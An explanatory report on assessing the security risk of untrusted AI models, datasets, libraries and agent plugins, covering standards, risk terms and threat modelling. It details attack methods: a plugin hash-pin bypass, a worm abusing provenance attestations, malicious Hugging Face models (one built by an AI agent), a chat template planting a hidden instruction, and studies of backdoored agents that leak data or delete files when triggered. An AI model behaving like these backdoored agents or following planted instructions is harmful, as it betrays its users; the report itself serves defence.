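# Risk assessment for untrusted AI components

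## What an untrusted AI component is and what its assessment must decide

Risk assessment for untrusted AI components is a branch of security risk management. It covers the models, datasets, software libraries, tools and services that an organisation takes from outside to build an AI system, when their documentation or security does not justify relying on them unchecked. The assessor works out how such a component could cause harm, how likely and how severe that harm would be, which measures would reduce it, and whether the organisation should use the component at all. Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, found in their research on AI supply chains that organisations rely more and more on components and services outside their direct control (Plexal and GCSCC, 2026).

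Suppose a payments firm wants a better way to detect fraud, with fewer false alarms. Each false alarm delays a genuine payment, annoys a customer and takes up an analyst's time. The firm searches a public model hub, a website where people publish trained models for others to download, and finds a fraud-detection model that gives fewer false alarms than any rival. The model has no documentation, and its maker, when asked, can supply nothing more.

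The firm and all its figures are fictional, but its predicament comes from Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned to explain its own code. In the guide, the finder is a software vendor, for which a low false-alarm rate is a selling point.

At this stage the firm knows little about the model beyond its low false-alarm rate, which means that it rarely stops honest payments. The firm can also measure how much fraud the model misses by running it on past payments, but those results hold only for similar payments. Someone could have trained the model to approve any payment with a particular odd combination of amount and merchant code. Security researchers call this a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The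 test results would still look excellent unless the firm's records happened to contain the trigger.

### Kinds of component, and what "untrusted" means

The fraud model is a model file made up mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that the maker's computers adjusted during training. The firm downloads the file, runs it on its own machines, and can scan and test it for as long as it likes, but it cannot read the weights as a programmer reads source code. Some file formats can also contain program code that runs when someone loads the model.

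A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. The customer sends it data and gets answers through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. The customer therefore never has a copy of the model to examine, and the provider can replace the model without the customer noticing. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a company that picks a poorly documented chatbot API because it handles many languages well.

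A dataset causes harm through the model that the organisation trains on it, because flaws in the data end up in the model. Sometimes an attacker has planted malicious examples to change how the trained model behaves, which is called data poisoning. A library is ordinary software that other programs call, and its user can often read the source code. It runs with the permissions of the program that calls it, so a bad library can access whatever that program can. Sotiropoulos's cases include a library for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that contains undocumented techniques, and a content filter with hardly any documentation. The filter can do damage without an attacker if it misses harmful text that its user relies on it to catch.

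Tools and skills belong to AI agents, which are models that act by calling other software. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as one that looks up an account or sends an email. An agent skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads and carries out with its user's permissions. Because the agent follows instructions, a sentence of plain English in a skill can do what malicious code does. The first draft of DSIT's code, in its 2024 *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, listed components ranging from models and data to software libraries, middleware, frameworks and external APIs. It did not list skills, though the word "components" is broad enough to include them.

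Calling any of these components untrusted means that the user lacks evidence about it and would have to take it on faith. The word doesn't accuse the maker of anything. The person who built the fraud model may be a capable and honest student who never wrote a model card, the short document in which a maker states what a model is for, what went into it and where it fails. If the student later supplied training records that the firm could check, the same file would deserve more trust. A model card from a well-known company is still only a set of statements, and an attacker who has broken into the company's account can publish under its name.

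The evidence an assessment needs also depends on how the component will be used. A firm that uses a fraud model to approve or block live payments needs stronger evidence than a student trying the same model on a laptop.

### What the standards ask

The main European text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which carries the number EN 304 223. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies that the European Union officially recognises as makers of European standards. It published this one in December 2025. Many of its provisions would apply to the fraud model, but three, under the heading of supply-chain security, deal specifically with poorly documented or poorly secured components:

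- Provision 5.2.3-2: a system operator that chooses to use or adapt a model or component that is "not well-documented or secured" must be able to justify the decision through documentation. ETSI's example of a reason is that no other supplier exists.
- Provision 5.2.3-2.1: in such a case, developers and system operators must have mitigating controls and undertake a risk assessment linked to the component.
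- Provision 5.2.3-2.2: system operators must share this documentation with end-users in an accessible way.

Under provision 5.1.2-4, anyone who uses an external component must carry out a security risk assessment and due diligence, however well documented the component is. Provision 5.2.3-3 also requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. For poorly documented components, the three provisions above add a written justification, an explicit requirement for controls and a duty to tell users.

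ETSI does not specify how much documentation is enough. Its closest guidance is a list of what developers should record about their own systems, including the sources of training data, the intended scope and limitations, and potential failure modes. The fraud model comes with none of these, so its documentation is inadequate by any reasonable standard. ETSI also sets no level of risk at which an organisation must reject a component. System operators choose controls based on several considerations, including cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". The payments firm must therefore set its own assessment method and risk limit.

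The assessment must also be kept separate from the justification for using the model. The vendor in Sotiropoulos's version justifies its choice by documenting how the model compares with others, and relies mainly on the low false-alarm rate. That is a good reason to want the model, but it has no bearing on whether the file contains malicious code or the weights contain a backdoor. The guide therefore also recommends a risk assessment with scans and adversarial tests, and controls such as closer monitoring and a gradual start on low-risk cases. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the example and the advice almost word for word.

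Each party's share of this work depends on whether it is a developer, a system operator or both. A developer creates or adapts a model or AI system. A system operator deploys or maintains one in its own infrastructure, or does so for others under contract. The unknown person on the hub is a developer. The payments firm becomes a system operator when it deploys the model. If it also trains the model further on its own payment data, it becomes a developer too and takes on a developer's duties to test and document the resulting model.

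The hub probably has no duties under DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which says that organisations that only offer or sell models, without developing or deploying them, are unlikely to be in scope. If so, and with the maker unable to help, the firm must do the whole assessment itself.

The duty to share documentation with end-users clearly covers the fraud analysts who act on the model's scores, since ETSI defines end-users as the employees and consumers who use an AI system. It is less clear whether the duty covers a cardholder whose payment the model blocks, because cardholders do not use the model in any ordinary sense. ETSI also has a category called "affected entities", but defines it as those "not directly affected" by the system, which looks like a drafting error. A careful firm would write something for cardholders anyway, but would leave out a full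 account of the model's weak points because publishing one would help fraudsters.

### Where the wording comes from

The three provisions originated in the UK. The National Cyber Security Centre issued guidelines for secure AI development with American and other partners in November 2023, and DSIT based its 2024 draft code on them. Under that draft, developers had to be able to justify using a poorly documented component and share their explanation with users, but they did not have to carry out a risk assessment.

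In the final Code, published in January 2025, DSIT moved the duty to justify onto system operators and added the requirement for controls and an assessment. The change makes sense because the organisation that puts a component into service knows what data the component will see and what will happen if it fails, while the original developer usually knows neither. ETSI then adopted the wording unchanged, first in a technical specification of April 2025 and then in the European standard. ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

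Both texts are voluntary. The Code uses "shall" throughout, but DSIT defines the word as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so it binds only those who have chosen to follow the Code. The European standard also binds only those who choose to follow it, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The Estonian catalogue of standards lists "None" under directives and regulations for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that ETSI's specification for checking compliance (conformity assessment) was still in development.

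### The vocabulary of risk

ETSI relies on risk management terms but defines few of them. Its glossary has entries for risk assessment and threat modelling, but none for threat, vulnerability, likelihood, impact or residual risk. The following example, which is much smaller than the fraud model and uses invented figures, introduces these terms. A small online shop uses a free library to detect the language of customers' emails.

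A threat is a person, event or fault that could cause harm. Here it is a criminal who takes over the account of the library's maintainer and publishes a new version that steals passwords. A maintainer who loses interest and leaves a serious bug in place is also a threat, though not a hostile one. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat do its harm. Here, the shop's two servers install every new version of the library automatically, without review. A scenario combines the threat, the vulnerability and the harm into one specific way the component leads to a loss. In this example, the criminal takes over the account, the servers install the bad version, and the shop has to pay for the clean-up.

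Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens within a stated period, and impact is what it costs if it does. The owner puts the likelihood at 2% a year and the impact at £50,000. Multiplying the two gives the expected annual loss:

0.02 × £50,000 = £1,000 a year

Nearly every year will cost nothing and a rare one will cost £50,000, so no actual year will cost the average of £1,000. The average is useful for comparing scenarios and judging how much a remedy is worth, but anyone who looks only at the average can miss a loss large enough to close the shop.

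That £1,000 is the inherent risk, the risk before the shop applies any control. A control is a technical, organisational or contractual measure that makes a scenario less likely or less costly. The owner decides to keep the library at its current version and to have someone read the changes before either server installs a new version. If this cuts the likelihood to 0.4% a year, the expected annual loss falls to £200, and this remaining risk is called the residual risk.

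Residual risk depends on how well the controls work in practice. Suppose the technician changes the setting on one server but forgets the other. The criminal's version can still get in through the second server, so the likelihood stays at 2% and the residual risk at £1,000, even though the shop's records show a control in place.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an organisation has decided in advance to bear. If the owner has set a limit of £500 a year for any one piece of free software, a risk of £200 a year is acceptable and one of £1,000 is not. Deciding in advance matters because people who set the limit after seeing the result tend to set it just above that result.

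Organisations should expect some residual risk after they apply controls. In its 2024 draft, DSIT asked them to accept that "a level of risk will remain". The final Code and the European standard instead refer to "a higher level of risk", without specifying what it is higher than. The drafters may have meant higher than in ordinary software, which would fit their view that AI brings its own security risks.

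### From the component to a decision

The term "risk assessment" needs more care than the others. ETSI uses it for the whole process of finding what might threaten an AI system's security or functionality, analysing those threats and mitigating them. Because this definition includes functionality, it helpfully covers a model that simply works badly. Including mitigation is awkward, however, because Provision 5.2.3-2.1 calls for mitigating controls and a risk assessment as though they were separate, when ETSI's definition of risk assessment already includes mitigation.

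ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk assessment more narrowly, as identifying risks, analysing them and evaluating them against criteria. Doing something about the risks is a separate activity, which ISO calls risk treatment. An organisation that follows ISO's usage can therefore truthfully report a finished risk assessment before it has put any controls in place, but a reader used to ETSI's definition would take that report to mean much more. Separating assessment from treatment also helps prevent a common mistake, in which an analyst scores a risk as low because a control is planned, and the organisation then drops the control because the risk is low.

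The steps below keep ISO's separation and cover everything in ETSI's definition. They help the payments firm decide whether to use this model for this purpose, use it more narrowly, or not use it at all. The firm has to weigh that choice against its alternatives, which include a documented rival with more false alarms. In practice the steps overlap. A test may reveal a scenario that nobody had considered, and if the residual risk is too high, the firm must go back and look for better controls.

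1. Record the component. The firm takes in the file and whatever the maker and the hub can supply, and produces a description of what the component is, where it came from and which data and systems it can reach.
2. Identify how it could cause harm. From that record the firm produces a list of scenarios.
3. Test it. The firm takes the scenarios and the component itself, and produces evidence for or against each scenario, along with a note of what the tests could not reach.
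4. Estimate likelihood and cost. From the scenarios and the test evidence come the inherent risks.
5. Choose controls. The firm sets the inherent risks against the price of possible measures, and produces a set of controls with someone responsible for each.
6. Work out what remains. The inherent risks, together with evidence of how well the controls work, give the residual risks.
7. Decide. The firm compares the residual risks with its tolerance, the model's benefits and the alternatives, and produces a decision, the written justification and the account for end-users.
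8. Keep the assessment valid. Monitoring results, incidents and changes to the component or its use come in, and the firm confirms the decision, revises it or withdraws the model.

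## Recording what the component is, where it came from and what it can reach

The first step produces a record, about a page long, of what the component is, who made it, what it was made from, what it will be able to reach, and what the assessor could not find out. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, compare this kind of record with food labelling. A food manufacturer prints a batch number on each packet and records the batch numbers of its ingredients. If an ingredient is found to be contaminated, the manufacturer can recall only the affected packets, and the supplier can warn everyone else who bought from the same batch. An organisation that knows which datasets and base models its AI systems were built from can likewise withdraw only the affected systems when somebody reports a poisoned dataset.

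ETSI requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets, including the connections between them (provision 5.2.1-1), and to have ways to track, authenticate and secure those assets and control their versions (5.2.1-2). It does not prescribe a form for the inventory. Whatever form the firm chooses, each entry should show how the assessor knows the information in it. The payments firm can measure the fraud model's file size itself, but it has to take the uploader's name from the hub page, and it does not know what the training data was.

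### Versions and hashes

The record needs the model's exact version, the address and date of the download, and a hash of every file. The model's name is not enough to identify it, because the maker can upload a new file under the old name.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the whole content of a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters however large the file is, and changing one of a model's weights produces a completely different string. It is designed to make it infeasible to construct two different files with the same hash. If the firm calculates the hash today and again in six months, and the two match, the file has not changed.

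A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. ETSI requires developers to release hashes so that others can check that a component is authentic, but this works only if users get the hash through a channel that an attacker does not control. An attacker who breaks into the developer's hub account and replaces the file can also replace the hash posted beside it.

The fraud model's maker published no hash, so the firm has nothing to compare its copy with. The firm should still calculate a hash on the day of the download, because without one nobody could later show that the file scoring payments is the one that passed the tests. For a hosted model, the firm can record only the provider's name for the version and the date it used that version.

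### Signatures and attestations

A digital signature adds information about who published the file. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed the file and it has not changed since. The person checking still needs another way to know whose key it is.

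A valid signature is no evidence that the file is safe, because a model with a backdoor passes the check as easily as a sound one if its publisher signed it. The publisher may be dishonest or careless, or someone may have stolen the key.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a file was produced. For ordinary software, it usually names the repository (the store that holds the source code and its history), the exact revision of the code, and the automated process that built the package. If the signature is valid and the build service is sound, the package came from that source and was built by that process. The source or the process may still be untrustworthy, and attackers exploited this in 2026.

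### Plugin4Shell: a hash that nobody compared

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw in four widely used AI coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Users extend these agents with plugins from online marketplaces. To stop a plugin's author from swapping in bad code after a review, the marketplace "pins" the plugin by recording the hash of the revision that the reviewers approved. The agent is supposed to install only that revision.

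Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how an attacker could bypass the pin. Plugin repositories use git, a program that lets developers keep several named versions of the code, called branches. A branch can have almost any name, including a 40-character string that looks exactly like a revision's hash. An attacker who controls the repository creates a branch with the approved hash as its name, fills it with malicious code and makes it the default. When the agent requests the approved hash, git matches it to both the revision and the branch, and uses the branch. The agent then installs the attacker's code but reports that it successfully installed the approved revision. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw, in which it fetched the right revision but a branch with a particular name could replace it in the next step.

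The agents used the hash to request the code but never checked that the code they received matched it, so this worked without anyone breaking the hash function. The fix is one line that makes this check and stops the installation if it fails. Constantin reported that by 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixed versions (Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0). Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool.

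AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's machine resolves the pin to code. The company sells its own marketplace and filter and says their users were safe, so it benefits from alarm about competing products. But two of the vendors changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

The assessor should therefore calculate the hash from the files on the machine. Copying the requested version, or the version an installer reported, would have produced a false entry in this case. The record of a plugin should also give the version of the agent that installed it.

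### Miasma: an attestation that nobody read

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of JavaScript packages from the software company Red Hat on npm, the main public registry for such packages. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 packages and more than 90 malicious versions, and Wiz (2026), a security company, put the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. Most were ordinary web software, but three had names ending in "mcp", the abbreviation of a protocol that connects AI models to tools. The malicious code, called Miasma, ran as soon as someone installed a package. It searched for passwords and keys and used them to infect more packages. Tenable, another security company, counted at least 89 affected packages across three waves between 1 and 5 June.

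The packages carried valid provenance attestations. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), written while the firm was still investigating, gives the most detailed explanation. Red Hat's packages used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package if it comes from a named repository and from a release script with a particular filename. The attackers controlled a maintainer's account. They created a branch in the repository, added a counterfeit script with the right filename, published from that branch and then deleted it, in one case about a second after creating it. This bypassed Red Hat's main branch, where changes needed a review. npm does not check which branch a package comes from unless the maintainers have set up an extra restriction. BoostSecurity could not see these maintainers' settings, but inferred from the attack's success that they had not set one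 up.

The attestations were accurate. They named both Red Hat's repository and the throwaway branch, and the branch name is in a permanent public log. Customers who checked for a valid attestation from the right repository would have accepted the package unless they also required a release branch.

The mistake in this attack was to read "built in Red Hat's repository" as "approved by Red Hat". Tenable puts the blame in the wrong place when it describes the attack as defeating the highest tier of supply-chain integrity checks. Microsoft does call the provenance "forged" on the other maintainers' packages that the worm spread to, but the worm got those attestations through Sigstore, the public signing service that honest publishers use. A simple signature check might well have passed them too. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms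 that attackers used a compromised GitHub account and that the company removed the bad versions, but does not discuss the attestations.

Wiz also noticed that the published packages did not match the source code in their repositories, which a careful user could have checked. The payments firm cannot do the same check on a model, because the weights have no source code to compare them with. Without the training data, the firm also cannot repeat the training to see whether it gets a similar model.

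### What went into the component

The next entries are the maker, the base model, the training data, the licence and the dependencies. The base model matters because many makers further train somebody else's model, so flaws in the original can survive in the new one. A licence on the hub page may allow commercial use, but the uploader may have had no right to grant that permission if the base model or the data came with stricter terms.

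Dependencies are the other software that the component needs in order to run. The list has to include the dependencies' own dependencies. Miasma's code ran whether someone had installed an infected package directly or had installed another package that relied on it.

An AI bill of materials puts these entries into a form that software can read. The two main formats, CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, began as ways to list ordinary software. In January 2025 Sotiropoulos warned that software bills of materials did not cover models or datasets, and suggested that the fraud-detection company write its own machine-learning version and check it with a script. Later that year, Sheh and Geappen found that both formats had gained fields for trained models, including their training datasets, provenance, licence and integrity.

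An assessor wants both a bill of materials and a model card. The bill of materials has been compared to a list of ingredients, and the model card to a nutrition label, because the card concentrates on how well the model performs.

A bill of materials, like a model card, is not proof that its contents are accurate. A program can inspect a machine and list its installed libraries fairly reliably, but no program can recover a complete list of training datasets from a model's weights, so that part of the bill rests on the maker's word. The maker's signature on a bill shows who made the claims in it, not whether they are true.

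A bill of materials is mostly useful later, when a problem is found in a component. When Microsoft published its list of malicious versions, an organisation with machine-readable bills for all its systems could search them for every name on the list instead of having to go through its machines.

### What the component does and what it can reach

Some of the harm a component can do depends on where the organisation puts it. The record should therefore list every system, secret and data store the component will be able to reach, including those it has no reason to use. In Miasma, for example, the infected packages were mostly parts for web pages, which have no use for a developer's passwords. But they ran on developers' machines and build servers, where the code could collect cloud credentials, login keys, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

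Agents make the list longer, because their plug-ins and skills run with the user's permissions. Red Hat (2026), in advice on securing Claude Code plug-ins, notes that no part of a plug-in runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a program can touch. One part can also call another. For example, a skill can run a command that starts a script, which then contacts an outside server. The assessor has to follow this chain to its end, because an entry such as "formats documents" describes the skill's purpose but not what it can reach.

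Under ETSI provision 5.1.2-6, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work, and the organisation must assess the risk of each. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 covers unneeded functions, and gives the example of a model that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one. An attacker can still get in through an unused image function. The component's record should list such functions so that the organisation can switch them off or, if it can't, include them in the assessment.

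The record should also note whether the component's file format allows code to run when the file is loaded. If it does, that code can reach everything the program loading it can reach.

### What to ask the supplier

ETSI requires due diligence on any external provider (5.1.2-7). Its list of what developers should document about their own systems also makes a good basis for questions. A firm might ask:

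- Which data did you train on, including data for fine-tuning and feedback from people? If it came from public websites, from which addresses, and when?
- Which model did you start from, and which version of it?
- What is the model for, and in what circumstances does it fail?
- Which tests did you run, and can we see the results?
- What is the hash of the file, and where can we find it other than on the download page?
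- How will you tell us about security flaws and new versions?
- For a hosted model, how long do you keep our data, do you train on it, and can we stay on a fixed version?

ETSI asks developers to record the addresses and dates of public training data because people usually discover that such data is poisoned after training, if they discover it at all. Without both, a developer cannot tell whether the poisoned version went into the model.

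The assessor should ask suppliers for things that the firm can check. If a supplier replies only that "We take data quality very seriously", the assessor should record that it did not answer. Sotiropoulos suggests that a small organisation send its suppliers a simple self-assessment checklist. This takes little effort and is better than nothing, though a completed checklist is still only the supplier's own account. The firm can learn more from a supplier's refusal to agree to contract terms. In one of Sotiropoulos's scenarios, a company building a chatbot wants its contract to cover encryption, data retention and a ban on training with customer data. The model provider refuses, and the company moves to another provider.

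It is often hard to know whom to ask. Sheh and Geappen identify poor visibility of the supply chain as a key gap in managing AI risk, and note that users tend to carry the most risk while knowing the least. They base this on a survey of standards and earlier research, and did not measure how many organisations lack the information. They propose dividing the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and asking who created, hosts and uses each one. The hub only hosts the fraud model, so it may have records of when the account opened and whether the file has changed since, but not of where the training data came from. The uploader created the model, and a bank, payment processor or simulation program presumably created the data.

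A firm with hundreds of suppliers cannot question them all equally closely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an inventory that ranks suppliers by how critical they are, continuous assessment of each, and security requirements that suppliers must pass on to their own subcontractors. The draft is for AI laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, and most of it would be far too much for a payments firm. But ranking suppliers takes little effort and would help the firm decide which ones to question most closely.

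### The finished record and its unknowns

The payments firm's record might look like this. The details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry | How the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hub address, revision and download date | Observed |
| Hash | SHA-256 of each file, calculated at download | Measured |
| Signature or attestation | None | Observed |
| Maker | Name of a hub account; real identity unknown | Hub page |
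| Base model | Unknown | Asked; the maker could not supply it |
| Training data | Unknown | Asked; the maker could not supply it |
| Licence | Allows commercial use; maker's right to grant it unconfirmed | Hub page |
| Dependencies | List of libraries with versions | Measured |
| Code on loading | The format allows it; whether this file contains any is unknown | File format; scan still to come |
| Unneeded functions | None apparent | Observed |
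| Data it receives | Details of each payment, including amount and merchant code | Firm's own design |
| What it can reach | The scoring server, which holds a password for the payments database and has an open internet connection | Firm's own design |
| What its output does | Approves or blocks live payments | Firm's own design |

The firm can already act on the entry on reach by removing access the model doesn't need. A model that receives payment details and returns a score doesn't need a database password or an internet connection, and the firm would probably not have noticed that it had either without writing this down.

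For each unknown, the assessor should write down who asked whom about it and when, what harm the missing fact could conceal, and what evidence would settle the matter. The unknown training data, for example, could conceal a planted backdoor, or an innocent mismatch if the maker trained the model on payments from another country where fraud looks different. Tests on the firm's own past payments can reveal the mismatch but cannot rule out the backdoor.

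The firm carries both possibilities into the later steps as scenarios, and the analyst must not set the likelihood of either to zero just because nobody answered the question. If the tests cannot narrow the uncertainty, the estimate has to cover a wide range, and the firm may have to pay for extra controls or give the model a smaller job. These drawbacks count against the undocumented model when the firm compares it with the documented rival that raises more false alarms.

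## Identifying how the component could cause harm

Threat modelling means working out how a system could come to harm before it does. The assessor uses it to turn the component's record into a list of scenarios, such as "code in the model file copies the customer database to an attacker's server". Each scenario must be more specific than "the model might be insecure", so that an analyst can test it, estimate the damage and choose a control for it.

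### From the record to a list of scenarios

For each data flow and permission in the record, the assessor asks what would happen if the component were malicious, compromised, manipulated through its input, or wrong. A component is malicious if its maker meant it to do harm, and compromised if an attacker has changed what an honest maker built.

The payments firm might start with the database password on its scoring server. If the fraud model's maker is malicious, code in the model file could use the password to copy customer records. An attacker who took over an honest maker's hub account could have added the same code. A manipulated or mistaken score could not expose the records, because the score only approves or blocks a payment.

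The firm then asks the same questions about the score, and this time every answer describes a possible loss. A malicious or compromised model might approve any payment that contains a trigger. A fraudster might design payments to score well. The model might also miss a kind of fraud that was absent from its training data.

Malicious and compromised components can do the same damage, but the assessor should consider both possibilities because a maker's good reputation is evidence only against malice. For example, *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes how the worm behind the Red Hat attack reached Microsoft's code on 5 June 2026. An attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to one Microsoft repository, and GitHub disabled 73 repositories in response.

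It also helps to record separately how an attack arrives, what triggers it and what damage it does, as the survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) does for attacks on AI agents. A download from a hub can deliver code that runs immediately or a backdoor that stays inactive for months until it is triggered. An assessor who writes only "malicious download" will probably treat these as one problem and choose a control that stops only one of them. But two entries can be merged if the attacks arrive by the same route, do the same damage and would be stopped by the same controls.

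Public catalogues of threats help the assessor find scenarios missing from the list. MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and gives each one a code. The OWASP AI Exchange is a free guide to attacks through a system's input, during its development and on the running software, with controls for each. Microsoft, for example, cites ATLAS entry AML.T0080, memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants instructions or false facts in an AI assistant's memory and so influences later conversations. If the record shows that an agent has a memory but no scenario mentions it, an assessor who checks the list against this entry will notice the gap.

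The assessor should use the catalogues after drawing up a first list. People who start from a catalogue tend to copy out general attacks and miss the ones that depend on their own set-up, such as a forgotten password on a server. Catalogues also lag behind attackers, who keep combining old methods in new ways.

### Code that runs when someone loads the component

Many models come in a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can run any command, so a program that loads the file may also run an attacker's code. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. This prevents the weights file from running code when it is loaded, but a model's repository can still include other files containing code.

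The security company JFrog found a case on 24 November 2026, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes in detail. A new account on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, published what looked like a tuned version of a Llama language model. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, and no real weights. The attacker had prepared three ways to start it:

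- The model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files. They ran if the user had switched on an option that lets a repository run its own code.
- Two pickle files contained the same program. Since version 2.6, the machine-learning library PyTorch has blocked such files by default.
- The chat template, a small script that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads, tried to break out of its restricted environment. Hugging Face's own loading library prevents this, but some other server software does not.

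Once running, the program collected the passwords and keys available to the process that had loaded the model. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firm that allows its servers to connect to Hugging Face might not notice this traffic, because ordinary downloads use the same site.

The attacker was an AI agent working for someone JFrog could not identify. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model that contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is evidence that the method works and costs little, but it does not show how often such attacks succeed.

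Popularity offers little protection. HiddenLayer, another security company, found malware in a trending Hugging Face repository advertised as a privacy filter. The malware stole browser data, screenshots and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

In some attacks, the malicious part is somewhere other than the weights or code that runs on loading. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 for malicious models in GGUF, a format that people often use to run language models on their own computers. Düzgün found five, with 2,428 downloads in total. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a model several times.

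Two of the five had a Windows remote-control program attached after the end of the weights, where the loading software never reads. After publishing the models, the attacker changed their chat templates to add a hidden instruction telling the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would unpack the program and start it. Düzgün found no earlier public report of this combination. Someone who checked the first version and then downloaded the model again after the change would have received a different template from the one they had checked.

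The figure of five in 3.27 million is less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out malicious models in other formats and JFrog's examples, which Hugging Face had already removed. It also doesn't count models whose harmful behaviour is in the weights.

Datasets and source code can carry the same danger. Kurmi reports that in the attack on Microsoft, the planted files ran as soon as a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or either of two popular code editors. The assessor should therefore ask what runs when someone opens, previews, installs or loads a component.

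### Backdoors in the weights

Microsoft (2026) explains that a backdoored model needs no malicious code because it has learned its response to the trigger in training. The problem is not confined to language models, since *BadNets*, an early study, showed that an attacker could distribute a backdoored image classifier and trigger it later. Because safetensors and the usual scanners deal only with code that runs on loading (*Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026), a file can pass all of these checks and still contain a backdoor.

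The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Someone who wanted the fraud model to approve certain payments could take records of real fraud, give them all the same unusual combination of amount and merchant code, and label them as legitimate. A model trained on enough of these records would learn to associate that combination with legitimate payments, and would otherwise behave normally.

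A trigger can also be a general property of the input. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* gives a topic, a date and an author as examples. For payments, the trigger could be a time of day or a type of shop. An analyst who looks only for strange values would miss such a trigger.

#### Three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how an attacker could plant backdoors at three points in an AI agent's development. The researchers trained their agents to imitate recorded examples of another agent at work, as companies often do. They used two benchmarks, one in which agents use software tools to serve customers and one in which agents carry out tasks on websites. In both, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

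| Where the attacker intervenes | What the attacker does | Attack success, customer service | Attack success, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies examples that pair the trigger with the leak | 97% with 100 poisoned examples | 99% with 454 |
| Base model | Publishes a backdoored model, which the victim then trains further on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Places where the training examples come from | Hides instructions in a web page or tool output, so that the agent being recorded leaks data | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 92% with 1,242 |

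The poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the training data. In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 worked about 1% of the time, but 100 worked almost every time. The backdoored agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so their owners would have had no reason to suspect them.

The result for base models matters to any firm that hopes to clean a downloaded model by training it further on its own data. In the website test, the researchers did this further training on the original data with every poisoned example removed, and the backdoor still worked every time. Poisoned examples had made up 25% of the original training data for the website model and 50% for the customer-service model. A backdoor planted with a smaller share might not survive as well, but a firm that downloads a model cannot know what share was used.

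An attacker can poison training data without direct access to it by hiding instructions in web pages or tool outputs. The agent being recorded reads and obeys the instructions, and the developer then trains a new agent on the recording. Because the hidden instructions also served as the trigger, Boisvert and colleagues also tested them as plain prompt injection, on agents without the poisoned training. The attack succeeded 17% of the time in the customer-service test and 41% in the website test, compared with 100% and 92% after the poisoned training. An organisation that collects its own training examples therefore needs a scenario for attacks through the websites and tools those examples come from.

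#### Harder conditions, and an attacker who controls the training

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Northeastern University and Microsoft (*Kerkoporta*, 2026) planted backdoors in two small programming models that can run on an ordinary computer. The trigger was text in a file or other material that an agent running on one of these models reads while working. It made the agent delete the user's files, start copying every later command to the attacker, or open a connection through which the attacker could control the machine. A hundred poisoned examples are not always enough to plant such a backdoor.

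The researchers started with about 2,400 clean examples and added poisoned ones. When they added 10% as many poisoned examples, or about 240, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never in unfamiliar code. At 25%, it worked in unfamiliar code between 33% and 63% of the time, and at 50%, it worked between 84% and 95% of the time. The poisoned examples also had to include written reasoning that mentioned the trigger before the model acted. Without that mention, the success rate in unfamiliar code fell to 1% or less.

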